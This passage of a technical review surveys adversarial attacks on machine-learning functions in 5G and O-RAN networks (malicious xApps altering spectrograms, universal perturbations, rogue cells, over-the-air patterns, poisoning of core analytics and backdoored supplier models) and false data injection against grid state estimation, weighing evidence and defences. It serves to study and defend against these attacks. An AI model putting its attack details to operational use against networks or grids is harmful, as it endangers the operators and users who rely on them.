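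Before the attack, the classifier was 99.9% accurate on three types of simulated 5G signal. The 20-step method reduced its accuracy to zero by changing each pixel by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the single-step method, accuracy levelled off at around 33%, the score expected from random guessing. Accuracy can fall below that level because the attacker pushes every answer away from the correct one. The same attacks also sharply reduced accuracy on a public set of recorded signals of four types, from an initial 98.5%.

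Their evidence for the later steps is weaker. The xApp ran on a laboratory controller, but the base station was a MATLAB simulation and a simple web server stood in for the shared database. The simulated base station responded to a chirp (a signal that sweeps across frequencies) by coding data more cautiously, and to a steady jamming tone by moving to another frequency. Under attack the xApp often reported a chirp, so the base station changed its coding when it should have changed frequency or done nothing. Average capacity fell and more bits were lost, but the researchers showed this only in graphs, without summary numbers. They did not test a defence.

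In 2024, Chiejina and colleagues replaced the simulated base station with a real one. They ran open-source cellular software on desktop computers with programmable radios. One radio acted as the base station, another as a phone, and a third transmitted the jamming signal. The attacker again had white-box access, and this time tried to make the xApp miss the jammer. With changes to the inputs capped at 0.1, the picture-based classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 0%, and the measurement-based one's from 97.9% to 3.7%. The researchers attribute the picture-based classifier's larger drop to the greater number of inputs in a picture.

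In the network test, the phone uploaded data for 180 seconds and the jammer was on for the second half. Throughput fell and the block error rate rose under both attack methods, though again the results appear only as curves. The single-step method did slightly more damage than the five-step version, which took longer to compute and so was slower to alter the newest data.

A person could see the changes to a spectrogram even at a cap of 0.03, but nobody looks at the spectrograms in a loop that runs about twice a second. It matters more that the test used one phone, a high-power jammer, and a simplified version of the link between base station and controller. The researchers also point out that the standard O-RAN division of work puts the lowest layer of signal processing in the radio unit, which limits the controller mainly to performance measurements. The recordings needed for spectrograms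 are available when the distributed unit does that processing instead. The fall from 97.9% to 3.7% is therefore more relevant to standard O-RAN sites than the fall to zero.

### The distillation defence

Chiejina and colleagues defended both classifiers with distillation, which trains a second copy of a model on the first copy's softened answers. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with

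P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Take scores of 4 for "jammed" and 0 for "clean", which are invented values. At a temperature of 1 the model gives 98% to "jammed". At a temperature of 10 it gives only 60%. The order of the classes is the same, but the softer figures show how close the model came to the other answer.

The researchers trained a "teacher" model at a high temperature, then a "student" of the same design at a temperature of 1. The student's training loss gave a weight of 0.9 to matching the teacher's soft probabilities and 0.1 to matching the true labels. Training on soft probabilities is meant to make the student generalise better and be less sensitive to small changes in its input. The researchers then installed the student in the xApp.

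With the attack capped at 0.1, the distilled picture classifier reached 96% accuracy and the measurement classifier 98.3%. Throughput returned to roughly its level without an attack. Distillation also outperformed adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attacked examples to the training data.

That comparison was less fair to adversarial training than it looks. The researchers used only changes of 0.02 in adversarial training, then tested the resulting model against changes up to five times as large. They also tried only two closely related attacks and left stronger ones for future work. Their results show that distillation stops those two attacks, but not that it would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

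### Traffic steering

An attacker who misled a traffic-steering xApp could affect service without a jammer, because the xApp decides which cell serves each phone. Dayaratne and colleagues, whose traffic-steering design the first section described, analysed this case in 2024 but ran no experiment. Besides altered measurements, they describe a malicious xApp that floods the controller's messaging system, so that the steering xApps cannot get their data, and one that makes conflicting requests until it overloads the part of the controller that resolves conflicts. They also warn that a malicious xApp could use the database to work out whether a particular person's phone was in the training data. They propose, but did not test, monitoring xApps for unusual behaviour, tighter access control, and a "zero-trust" design in which the controller repeatedly checks every application's identity and gives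 it only the permissions its task requires.

The closest measured experiment is in *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues, Intel Labs, 2024). It targeted a connection-management xApp, which assigns phones to cells. The xApp represents the network as a graph in which cells and phones are points, and the line between two points records the quality of their radio link. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that scores possible assignments, balancing total throughput against fairness.

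The simulations covered five layouts, each with six cells and 50 phones. Performance was measured by the coverage rate, the data rate at the fifth percentile of users, which reflects how well the network serves the people with the worst connections. Without an attack, the learned xApp did 54% better than a simple rule that connects each phone to the cell with the strongest signal.

An attack that maximises a steering model's error may only send a phone to its second-best cell, which does little harm. The attacker in this test therefore tried to push as many phones as possible onto a few cells, leaving others underused. It used the model itself to compute changes to the model's inputs, then wrote them in directly. Changes of at most 0.064, about 6% of each input's range, cut the coverage rate by 48%, to 0.16 gigabits per second. This was worse than the 0.2 achieved by the simple rule, which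 uses no model.

A rate of 0.16 gigabits per second (160 megabits) is still ample for most uses of a phone, so the simulation shows slower service for some users but no loss of service. The simulation also gave the attacker an unusually strong position. The xApp calculates its inputs from signal-strength readings, so an attacker who can alter only the stored readings has less direct control over the result.

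The defences the researchers tested did not address this attack. They tried adversarial training and a "regularised" form of training, which penalises the model when a small change in its readings would change its choice. Both raised the coverage rate by about 15% compared with an undefended model, but the false signal-strength readings in the test came from radio interference. In the later experiment *Rogue Cell* (2025), a rogue cell also misleads a steering xApp from the radio side. For an attacker inside the controller, Balakrishnan and colleagues recommended running the xApp in a protected area of the processor and encrypting its data. That would hide the model and make white-box attacks harder, but it would not obviously stop another xApp with valid write permission from storing false readings.

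### An attacker who cannot see inside the model

All these attacks on the controller relied on complete knowledge of the model, which a real attacker may not have. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't need that knowledge. A malicious xApp trains a copy of the classifier on the stored spectrograms and the classifier's outputs, then uses the copy to compute its changes.

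The copies matched the real classifier well. One built on a large image network called DenseNet agreed with it on 99.6% of pictures. But computing a change to a picture takes longer with a larger copy. The DenseNet copy needed four seconds per picture and a lighter one, MobileNet, needed 1.4 seconds, while the controller must act within one second. The attacker would have missed 87.5% of pictures with DenseNet and 64.5% with MobileNet, which is consistent with a new picture arriving about every half second.

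The researchers got around the time limit with a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every picture. For a classifier C, the pattern u has no element larger than the cap ε and satisfies C(x + u) ≠ C(x) for most pictures x. Adding the pattern takes almost no time, but because it has to work on every picture, it is weaker than one designed for a single picture. The figures below are the real classifier's accuracy at each cap.

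| Cap on change | Copy of the same design, new change for each picture | DenseNet copy, new change for each picture | DenseNet copy, one fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54.8% | 91.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 22.0% | 87.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 5.8% | 66.2% | 89.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.0% | 39.8% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 22.1% | 37.3% |

Gajjar and colleagues describe their attack as on par with white-box attacks, but the last column supports a more cautious reading. At a cap of 0.1, where the white-box attack of 2024 brought accuracy to zero, the fixed pattern had almost no effect. The classifier's accuracy fell below 50%, the level of random guessing, only at a cap somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, when some pixels may change by up to half their range. The pattern changed pixels unevenly, by about 0.16 on average. A monitoring program might still notice the same pattern in every picture, but nobody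 has tested this.

On the testbed, the fixed pattern still stopped the xApp from detecting the jammer reliably, and throughput fell. The attack that computed a new change for each picture did less harm on the testbed because it was often too late, despite its advantage in the table.

In 2025, Gajjar and colleagues also measured how much each defence increased the average change an attack needed to succeed. Distillation increased it by only 0.05, while adversarial training increased it by 0.16, to 0.35. Chiejina and colleagues had found distillation more effective than adversarial training. One likely reason for the difference is that the newer study trained on attacked examples at seven sizes from 0.02 to 0.5, seven for every clean example. Gajjar and colleagues attribute distillation's weakness to the fact that it hides the gradient an attacker would follow, but the attacker can get a usable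 gradient from a faithful copy of the model.

Adversarial training may work less well in practice than in this experiment, because the defender generated its training examples with the same DenseNet copy that the attacker used. An operator would not know which copy an attacker had built.

### An attack on a power-saving rApp

The same researchers also attacked an rApp, a type of application closer to commercial use than xApps. The rApp saved power by switching off spare cells when demand was low. Each sector had one coverage cell, which stays on, and two capacity cells for busy periods. The rApp's model used each cell's load to choose one of six actions, such as switching off both capacity cells. The researchers trained and tested it on 40 days of load data from a city network, recorded every 15 minutes.

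An rApp makes decisions over minutes or hours, so the attacker has more time and a wrong decision lasts longer. Computing a separate change for each input still took almost 30 minutes for 500 samples, which would be impractical across thousands of cells. The researchers therefore used a fixed pattern here too. With the change capped at 0.5, the pattern produced a wrong action in 90% of cases and the attacker's chosen action in 69%. With a cap of 0.1, the figures were 25% and 15%.

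The evidence for the effect on service comes from simulation with a commercial emulator. The attacker switched off two of six capacity cells at peak hours. Users of those cells moved to the coverage cell, which became overloaded, and total download throughput dropped. As in the steering experiment, the network slowed but kept running.

Attacks can also alter data other than measurements. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) considers a malicious xApp that edits stored signalling messages, replacing letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets. A person reading an edited message would see nothing wrong, but a conventional learned detector, which is meant to be a safeguard, may fail to recognise it. The paper proposes using a language model as the detector instead.

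### How a hostile application would get in

In the shared-database experiments, the malicious application was already installed on the controller and had permission to change the data that its victim read. The experiments do not show how likely an operator is to install such an application and give it that permission.

Researchers initially argued that the controller's databases lacked authentication or authorisation. Dayaratne and colleagues cited a study by the O-RAN ALLIANCE's own security group that had found this, and *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* still relied on the finding in 2025.

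The specifications have since become stricter. According to Gajjar and colleagues, an operator must now tie each xApp's identity to its credentials at registration, and the controller must authenticate the xApp before giving it access to the database. The operator issues a certificate to the application, and the controller can check whether the software package has been tampered with. The platform also restricts what each application can read or write according to its role. Similar rules apply to rApps. An operator that enforces all these rules has answered the original objection, but a given controller may not follow the specifications.

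Permission to write to the database matters most here. An interference classifier only needs to read spectrograms, and only the program that produces them needs to write them. If the controller enforced these limits, a malicious xApp could still copy the classifier by reading its inputs and outputs, but it could not carry out the attack through the database. None of the shared-database experiments tested whether an attacker could bypass such a restriction.

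But some applications need write permission. Gajjar and colleagues give the example of a malicious rApp whose job is to combine and clean performance data for other applications. It could falsify the figures while doing the job the operator installed it to do, and no access rule would stop it.

Operators may also grant overly broad permissions by mistake. Gajjar and colleagues cite security failures at operators, including a configuration error at Virgin Media O2 that exposed the locations of its 4G customers and a malware attack that leaked almost 27 million user records from SK Telecom. These cases show that large operators make basic security mistakes, but none involved an xApp or rApp, so they do not show how often operators would misconfigure a radio controller.

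A valid signature shows who supplied an application and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but a supplier can sign harmful code, knowingly or not. According to Gajjar and colleagues, Cheng-Feng Hung and colleagues demonstrated in 2024 that signed xApps could misuse the link to the base station to extract data or manipulate scheduling. Checks at installation can also miss harmful code that stays inactive until later.

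An attacker could therefore go through a supplier the operator already trusts. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for ORAN RIC Applications* (2026) sorts the opportunities by stage of the supply chain. An attacker could corrupt a software library or the system that builds the application, replace a package in the store from which operators download it, or exploit weak checks when the operator installs it. The paper argues that these attacks, which are familiar from other software, would carry over to radio controllers.

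Learned models make vetting harder still. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) reports that many operators cannot afford to train a good reinforcement-learning xApp, and describes a growing market in ready-trained models from outside suppliers. A supplier or an intruder could train a backdoor into such a model, so that it behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its input. Inspecting the code would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in the model's numerical weights. The attacker needs neither a second xApp nor write permission, since the model is already compromised when the operator receives it.

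The main counterargument is that few operators run applications of this kind. Dayaratne and colleagues counted 14 commercial O-RAN deployments in May 2024, but that figure covers open radio equipment in general, and most xApps are still in laboratories. An operator with only a handful of applications can vet each one, so an attack through an unknown developer's application is unlikely today. Vetting offers less protection against a compromised supplier, and that protection will weaken if operators move to open marketplaces of the kind Vodafone described in 2021.

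Commercial deployments are few, but operators such as AT&T already run third-party rApps on live networks, so a compromised rApp is a more immediate concern than a compromised xApp. Researchers have tested the rApp attack only on an emulator, however. Attacks through xApps have stronger testbed evidence but far fewer commercial targets. The experiments and threat analyses above include no case of a malicious application on an operator's working controller, so the claim that an attacker could get one there rests on argument and on laboratory demonstrations of particular weaknesses.

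Operators could also monitor applications after installing them. Gajjar and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of xApps and rApps, checks for unusual changes in the shared data, and regular audits of permissions, but they tested none of these. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) notes that the current specifications still lack a way to verify an application's integrity while it runs. It proposes attestation, in which the platform repeatedly checks that the running software is the version the operator approved. That would catch an xApp that an intruder modified after installation, but not one that was malicious when the operator approved it. In that case, the operator still depends on vetting, narrow permissions and monitoring of what the application does.

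## False inputs from the radio side and to the 5G core

An attacker with no application on the radio controller can still try to corrupt the data that a network's models use. An outsider has some influence over all of this data, which includes reports from cells and phones, the signal that reaches the antennas, and the core's subscriber records. Jamming, which drowns out the legitimate signal with noise, is simpler because it requires no knowledge of any model. Misleading a model from outside is therefore worth the effort only if it achieves something that jamming cannot.

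### False reports from cells and phones

Several companies may run cells under one controller, and *Rogue Cell* examines what happens when one of them falsifies its reports. The paper assumes that the company serving a phone receives a fee from the phone's own operator, so a dishonest company would profit from attracting phones that would get better service elsewhere.

In the test network, the steering xApp uses a learned model to predict a phone's service quality from measurements the cells report, such as throughput and load. The dishonest company knows the steering method and trains its own copy of the model. It uses the copy to search for changes to its cell's figures that raise the predicted quality to a higher category, such as from "average" to "good", and then reports the altered figures.

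The researchers ran real O-RAN controller software on a simulated radio network with six cells and 50 moving phones. When one cell sent false reports, the average number of phones it served rose from 4.3 to 10.6, about two and a half times as many. The paper's abstract calls this "248.5% greater", but the increase is 148.5%. The worst-affected neighbour went from serving 14.3 phones to 8.2, and to 7.2 in a second test with two cells sending false reports. These phone counts show that the controller made wrong decisions, but not how much anyone's service suffered.

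This attack may not require a learned model. A simple rule that sends phones to the least loaded cell would also fail if a cell reported less load than it had. The underlying weakness is that the controller trusts the data each cell reports about itself.

Operators often share networks. Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica share sites in Germany, and four British operators use the same indoor cells. But these partners have contracts with one another, and if one partner's cells suddenly attracted far more phones, the others would probably question its bills. The researchers add that an attacker could compromise a cell through its supplier, which would extend the threat to networks with a single operator.

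The defence uses neural networks trained to reconstruct each cell's normal reports, with information from the rest of the network as context. It flags a report that differs too much from its reconstruction. In the test it flagged every false report, and 95.8% of the reports it flagged were false. Its overall accuracy was 99.2%.

Those three figures imply that about 18% of the test reports were false and that the detector flagged about 1% of the genuine ones. If only one report in 1,000 were false, the detector would flag the 100 false reports in every 100,000 and about 1,000 genuine ones, so ten of every eleven alarms would be wrong. The researchers eliminated false alarms in their test by judging several consecutive reports together, but this made the detector miss some attacks. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector, although a company that can copy the prediction model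 might be able to copy the detector too.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022) describes an attack in which compromised phones send manipulated signals to a traffic-steering system. The system misestimates the phones' quality of service and stores both the signals and its wrong estimates. When the operator retrains the models on the stored data, the errors can spread to decisions about legitimate phones. The attack as described requires white-box knowledge of the models and works only if nobody validates the measurements before retraining.

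### Signals designed to mislead a receiver

A transmitter near a base station can add a pattern to the signals the antennas receive, to mislead a neural network that processes them.

Zolotukhin, Miraghaie and colleagues (2022), in *On Assessing Vulnerabilities of the 5G Networks to Adversarial Examples*, tested this for eight functions that researchers have proposed for 5G. They ran 16 attack algorithms in simulation and used random noise to represent jamming. The table shows the percentage of normal performance lost for five of the functions, measured as accuracy for the first two and data rate for the others. The "best attack" is the most damaging of the 16 in each case.

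| Function | Noise at 10% of signal strength | Best attack at 10% | Noise at 100% | Best attack at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising how a signal encodes data (its modulation) | 3% | 96% | 75% | 100% |
| Detecting jamming | 8% | 59% | 46% | 100% |
| Choosing a beam from measurements in a lower frequency band | 1% | 63% | 36% | 86% |
| Choosing a beam from measurements of a quarter of the beams | 0% | 7% | 1% | 84% |
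| Estimating the radio channel | 0% | 4% | 11% | 84% |

For a model that reads the raw signal, 10% of the signal's amplitude is only 1% of its power, because power grows with the square of amplitude. A designed pattern has the greatest advantage over noise when the attacker has little power available. At full amplitude, noise alone already ruins modulation recognition, and a designed pattern adds little.

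The other three functions decode error-correcting codes and show the same tendency. In the most sensitive one, noise at 10% of signal strength raised the share of wrong bits from 4.1% to 4.3%, while the best attack raised it to about 15%.

Modulation recognition is the most vulnerable function in the table, but it matters little for ordinary 5G service because a 5G base station tells each phone which modulation to use. Channel estimation is closer to commercial use, since vendors are trialling learned versions of it. It was among the most robust functions at low attack strength, but the commercial models differ from the simulated one, so operators cannot assume the same robustness.

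The simulated attackers could change the models' inputs directly. According to Zolotukhin and colleagues, a real attacker should not see the exact inputs or the outputs of a model inside a base station unless the station's security has a serious flaw. They concluded that a fixed pattern would have the best chance of working, but left testing such patterns for future work. The table is therefore closer to an upper limit on the harm than to a forecast.

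Chen, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *AIR*, attacked a neural network that recovers transmitted information directly from the received signal. They pushed its bit error rate above 10% without knowing the model or the signals it would receive. Hiding a model's internals therefore does not protect it completely, but the attacker's signal still has to reach the receiver in a useful form.

### Why the patterns weaken over the air

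A designed pattern relies on the same coordination as the altered readings in the toy interference classifier, and the radio path can disturb it. A simple description of what the receiver gets is

r = h₁s + h₂δ + n

Here s is the legitimate signal, δ is the attacker's pattern and n is noise. The factors h₁ and h₂ describe what the paths from the two transmitters do to their signals. Each path weakens its signal and shifts its phase, the position of the wave within its cycle. In a linear model, the push from the pattern is proportional to

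|h₂| × |δ| × cos φ

where φ is the error in the attacker's estimate of the phase shift. With no error, the pattern has its full effect. At 90 degrees it has none, and at 180 degrees it pushes the score the wrong way for the attacker.

Small movements can cause errors of that size. At 5 GHz a radio wave is 6 centimetres long, so a path that is 3 centimetres longer than expected reverses the pattern. Reflections add further errors because copies of the signal arrive by several routes and can cancel one another (fading). An attacker outside the network can't easily measure the path from their own transmitter to the base station's receiver.

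Synchronisation is also a problem for the attacker. If the attacker's clock differs from the receiver's by one part in a million, the phase of a 5 GHz signal drifts by 5,000 cycles a second, or one cycle every 0.2 milliseconds. A model that takes as input 1,024 samples at 10 million samples a second covers about 0.1 milliseconds of signal. The phase shifts by about half a cycle in that time, so a pattern that helps the attacker at the start of the window hinders them by the end.

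*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) showed that a pattern designed for one receiver did not work against another because the radio paths to them differed. A pattern designed for all the paths together could fool every receiver, but the attacker would need information about all of those paths. Randomised smoothing, a defence in which a model classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers, reduced the attack's effect.

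Sandler, Relich and colleagues tested such patterns with real radios in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They wanted to hide friendly signals from a hostile listener that uses a classifier to recognise modulation. A US Navy contract funded the work. They used fixed patterns to save computing time, with either one pattern for all signals or a separate one for each type of modulation.

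They made the patterns tolerate phase errors by adding random phase shifts during design, a step they found crucial. In simulation, ordinary noise added after the pattern could still eliminate its effect. Patterns designed for individual signals survived more noise, but an attacker cannot compute them in time.

The radios were 4 to 16 feet apart, and one test had no direct line of sight. At 4 feet, the classifier's performance on attacked signals was 3.7% lower than in simulation, and the researchers report that the attacks still worked over the air. They also showed that a separate device could send the pattern without altering the original transmitter or synchronising with its signal.

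This is testbed evidence that a designed pattern can survive a short radio path. But a cable connected the two radios' clocks, which removed the drift described above, and the target was neither a 5G receiver nor a 5G function. An attacker hundreds of metres from a base station would have a weaker signal, an unknown path and no cable to synchronise the clocks. A 5G base station's beamforming may suppress the pattern further.

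### Corrupting the core's analytics

The core's standard analytics function, the NWDAF, learns from records that other core functions send it. Phones generate many of those records by connecting and moving around, so an attacker with ordinary devices has some influence over the records.

Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks*, studied a model of this kind, which predicts which base station a phone will use next and for how long so that the network can prepare capacity. The 3GPP standard defines the function's interfaces but not its models, so the researchers, from Lund University and Ericsson, built their own. They simulated 10,000 subscribers for five days on the layout of a real network in India, training the model on the first four days and testing it on the fifth.

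The attacker places devices with the same cloned subscriber identity near different base stations and switches them on in turn. To the network, they look like one phone moving back and forth, so nobody has to carry them around. With 100 hostile devices, the model's accuracy fell from 75% to 40% in the commuter scenario.

That figure overstates the harm. Accuracy for legitimate subscribers did not change, because the model used each subscriber's own history. The average fell because the hostile devices added many records that the model predicted badly. If a model gets 75 of 100 predictions right and someone adds 88 more that it gets wrong, its accuracy falls to 40%, but it still gets 75 of the original 100 right. In the researchers' full dataset, 200 hostile devices produced about 143,000 records, more than the 111,000 from 10,000 commuters.

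The researchers worry that an operator that sees accuracy drop may conclude that people's habits have changed and retrain the model on recent data, including the false records. Predictions for legitimate subscribers could then get worse, and the network would reserve capacity in the wrong places. The researchers did not test this retraining step, and they class their attack as one on a deployed model, not as poisoning. The simulation therefore supports the influence step, but the researchers argue for the harm to subscribers without demonstrating it.

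The false movements were also easy to spot. A standard clustering method separated them from real ones, partly because the hostile devices stayed connected for the same length of time at each stop. An attacker could vary the timing, but longer stays produce fewer false records. Some jumps were physically impossible, so an operator could filter them out with a basic speed check. When the researchers simulated an attacker who carried a batch of phones along a route, accuracy barely changed.

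A wrong output matters more if the core acts on it automatically. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (2025) describes a prototype that ends the data sessions of users whom the analytics function reports as abnormal. An attacker who could make a legitimate phone look abnormal might use such a system to disconnect it, but nobody has shown this attack on the prototype.

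Attackers might also corrupt the models or their data inside the core. *Hierarchical Network Data Analytics Framework for B5G Network Automation* (2023) proposes a design in which a central analytics function sends trained models to local ones, and argues that an attacker could change a model in transit. Zolotukhin, Zhang and colleagues, in their survey *On Attacking Future 5G Networks with Adversarial Examples* (2022), consider poisoning training data less realistic than misleading a deployed model, because it requires a major flaw in how the operator handles its data, such as training on data from an untrusted source.

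More recent work suggests that such flaws may exist, at least in laboratory software. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026) examined seven open-source 5G cores. In five of them, an ordinary smartphone with a valid SIM could send control messages to core components by hiding them in its data traffic. The paper focused on loss of service and hijacked sessions and did not involve AI. A phone that can reach core components might also be able to feed false records to the analytics, but that would take further steps, and operators' commercial cores may enforce stricter boundaries.

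The evidence is thin partly because researchers have had few realistic systems to attack. As late as January 2026, *Enhanced Open-Source NWDAF for Event-Driven Analytics in 5G Networks* described its network data analytics function (NWDAF) as the first open-source version for Free5GC, an open-source 5G core, that could collect events, store them and analyze them with machine learning. An earlier project used pictures of handwritten digits in place of network data.

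Research on defences has the same problem. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) is presented as a study of poisoning in O-RAN, but the researchers poisoned a standard set of 60,000 photographs and did not test their defence on network data. The defence splits the training data into 15 parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among the models, so a single false record can affect only one vote. With 20% of the data poisoned, however, all 15 models would be trained on false records, and the protection depends on how well each model tolerates them. Accuracy stayed above 80% at that level, but the defence requires 15 models instead of one, and the researchers point out that few people measure the energy this uses.

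Poisoning can also spread between base stations that train a model together. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*, studied a system in which base stations learn when to put cells to sleep and share model parameters but not raw data. Malicious updates from one participant lowered throughput and energy efficiency. Such updates are hard to detect because honest base stations' updates also differ from one another, depending on local conditions.

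### When misleading a model achieves more than jamming

Jamming is a better choice than adversarial signals for an attacker who only wants to cut off service in one area, because it works whether or not the network uses AI and the attacker doesn't need to know the radio path precisely. Zolotukhin and colleagues write in their survey that adversarial signals mostly have the same effects as jamming, such as slower data and lost services, and that operators can use many of the same countermeasures.

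Jamming can also mislead a model without careful design, so an outsider could use it with no knowledge of the model. *Rogue Cell* reports that jamming cut the coverage rate by up to 25% in the simulated steering experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, while an attacker who changed the model's inputs directly cut it by about 50%.

Misleading a model is more useful than jamming when the attacker wants a particular outcome. The dishonest cell operator wants more phones to connect to its cells, and jamming its competitors' cells would be easier to notice and might also disrupt its own service. Spectrum sharing is another example. In the United States, some mobile networks share a band with radar and must stop transmitting when a sensor detects it. Zolotukhin and colleagues describe an attack that makes a learned sensor miss the radar signal, so the mobile network keeps transmitting and interferes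 with the radar. The attacker can observe both the radar signal and whether the base station transmits, which makes it easier to copy the model than in most radio attacks. The attacker still needs to know the radio path to the sensor, and the evidence is limited to a proposed attack on a research model.

An attacker may also try to hide a jammer with a pattern that makes the jamming detector report a clean signal. This could delay the operator's response, although the jammer's effects on service would still be visible. In the Jyväskylä simulations, a pattern at 1% of signal strength instead made normal signals look jammed, cutting the detector's accuracy by 44%. Random noise of that strength had no effect. Such false alarms might lead an operator to waste time searching for a nonexistent jammer.

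The effects of poisoning can persist after the attacker has left, whereas a jammer's effect ends when it stops transmitting. A poisoned model shared by many sites could also cause errors well beyond the range of any transmitter. These would be the strongest reasons to attack the core's analytics, but they depend on the retraining step, which Al Atiiq and colleagues did not test.

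## False measurements in grid state estimation, and the learned detectors meant to catch them

An electricity control room checks whether its meter readings are physically consistent, whereas nothing in the simulated attack on mobility prediction checked whether a phone's movements were possible. After each state estimation, a test compares the readings with the estimated state of the grid. In false data injection, an attacker alters several measurements together so that they still pass the test. The basic attack does not involve AI, because both the estimate and the test are ordinary calculations. AI becomes a target when an operator adds a learned detector to catch what the test misses.

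### The estimate and the residual test

Engineers describe a grid as buses joined by lines. A bus is a connection point, roughly one substation. Alternating voltage rises and falls in a wave, and the wave at one bus can run slightly ahead of the wave at another. This difference in phase angle drives power along the line between them, so an operator can calculate the flows from the angles.

The simplest model is linear:

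z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown angles, and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H has one row per meter and depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. One bus is the reference, and its angle is set to zero. There are normally more readings than unknowns, which makes it possible to check the readings.

The control room picks the angles that fit the readings best, by weighted least squares:

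x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀWz

W gives more weight to accurate meters, and it cancels out if all meters are equally accurate. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate predicts. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold τ, the control room treats the readings as faulty. Operators set τ according to how many false alarms they will accept.

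In a simple example, three buses, A, B and C, are joined in a triangle, with a meter on each line. A is the reference, and the units are chosen so that the flow on each line equals the difference between the angles at its ends. The rows of H are then (1, 0) for the line from B to A, (0, 1) for C to A, and (1, −1) for B to C. The true angles at B and C are 0.1 and 0.3, and the meters have no errors.

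| Readings | B to A | C to A | B to C | Estimated angles at B and C | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0 |
| First reading falsified alone | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.167 and 0.333 | 0.058 |
| First and third falsified together | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 |

On this grid the third reading must equal the first minus the second. Changing the first reading alone breaks that rule, and the estimate spreads the disagreement over all three meters. If each meter had a typical error of 0.01, a threshold of about 0.02 would give a false alarm 5% of the time, and a residual of 0.058 would exceed it. Adding 0.1 to both the first and third readings keeps the rule intact, so the test raises no alarm and the control room believes the angle at B is twice its true value.

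### Why consistent false readings pass

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this works on any grid described by the linear model. The attacker chooses the error c that they want in the estimated angles and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

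z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. No threshold can separate the two cases, because the test sees the same number. In the triangle, c is (0.1, 0) and a is (0.1, 0, 0.1).

Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can build such a vector, whichever meters they are. That leaves fewer than n uncompromised meters, too few to determine all the angles. Any two meters are enough in the triangle, and any 70 are enough in the version of the 118-bus test grid that researchers often use, which has 186 line meters and 117 unknown angles.

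An attacker who can choose which meters to falsify may need far fewer. If the false estimate changes the angle at only one bus, only the readings near that bus have to change. In the triangle, those are the readings on the two lines that meet at B. The same would be true of a bus with two lines in a grid of hundreds of buses, if the only meters nearby were on those lines.

### Protected meters and moving-target defence

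The same algebra suggests a defence, which is to make the first two meters in the triangle impossible to falsify. The attacker must then leave both readings unchanged, which forces both entries of c, and therefore the whole attack, to be zero. Protecting any other two meters would also work, because any two rows of this H are independent. On a larger grid the operator has to protect n independent readings.

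For the 118-bus grid that means at least 117 of the 186 meters. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* that earlier researchers used graph theory to choose the meters, and that such defences need new hardware or the labour of redeploying sensors. Phasor measurement units, which time-stamp their readings by GPS, make false data harder to inject. But Li and colleagues also note that the communication standard for these units lacks necessary security mechanisms, so installing a unit does not by itself protect its readings.

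Moving-target defence makes an attacker's copy of H out of date. The operator deliberately changes the electrical properties of some lines, using devices that adjust how easily a line carries power. Suppose the line from B to C now carries 20% more power for the same difference in angle. The third reading must then be 1.2 times the difference between the other two. The old attack (0.1, 0, 0.1) no longer satisfies this relation, but it leaves a residual of only about 0.01, half the threshold in the example. An attack three times as large would leave 0.03 and set off the alarm. The defence therefore limits the size of undetected attacks more than it prevents them.

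Adjusting lines can also leave gaps. An attacker who raises the angles at B and C by the same amount does not change the flow between them, so adjusting that line does not expose the attack. With n unknowns and m readings, the false vectors that pass both before and after the change form a space of at least 2n − m dimensions. For 117 unknowns and 186 readings, that is at least 48 dimensions, however many lines the operator adjusts. Only a grid with at least twice as many readings as unknowns can close every gap this way.

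### Why researchers turned to learned detectors

The residual test checks only whether readings agree with one another. Consistent readings may still describe an unlikely grid state, such as a town drawing its evening load at four in the morning. A model trained on past readings might detect this, and it runs as software in the control room, so it needs no new meters.

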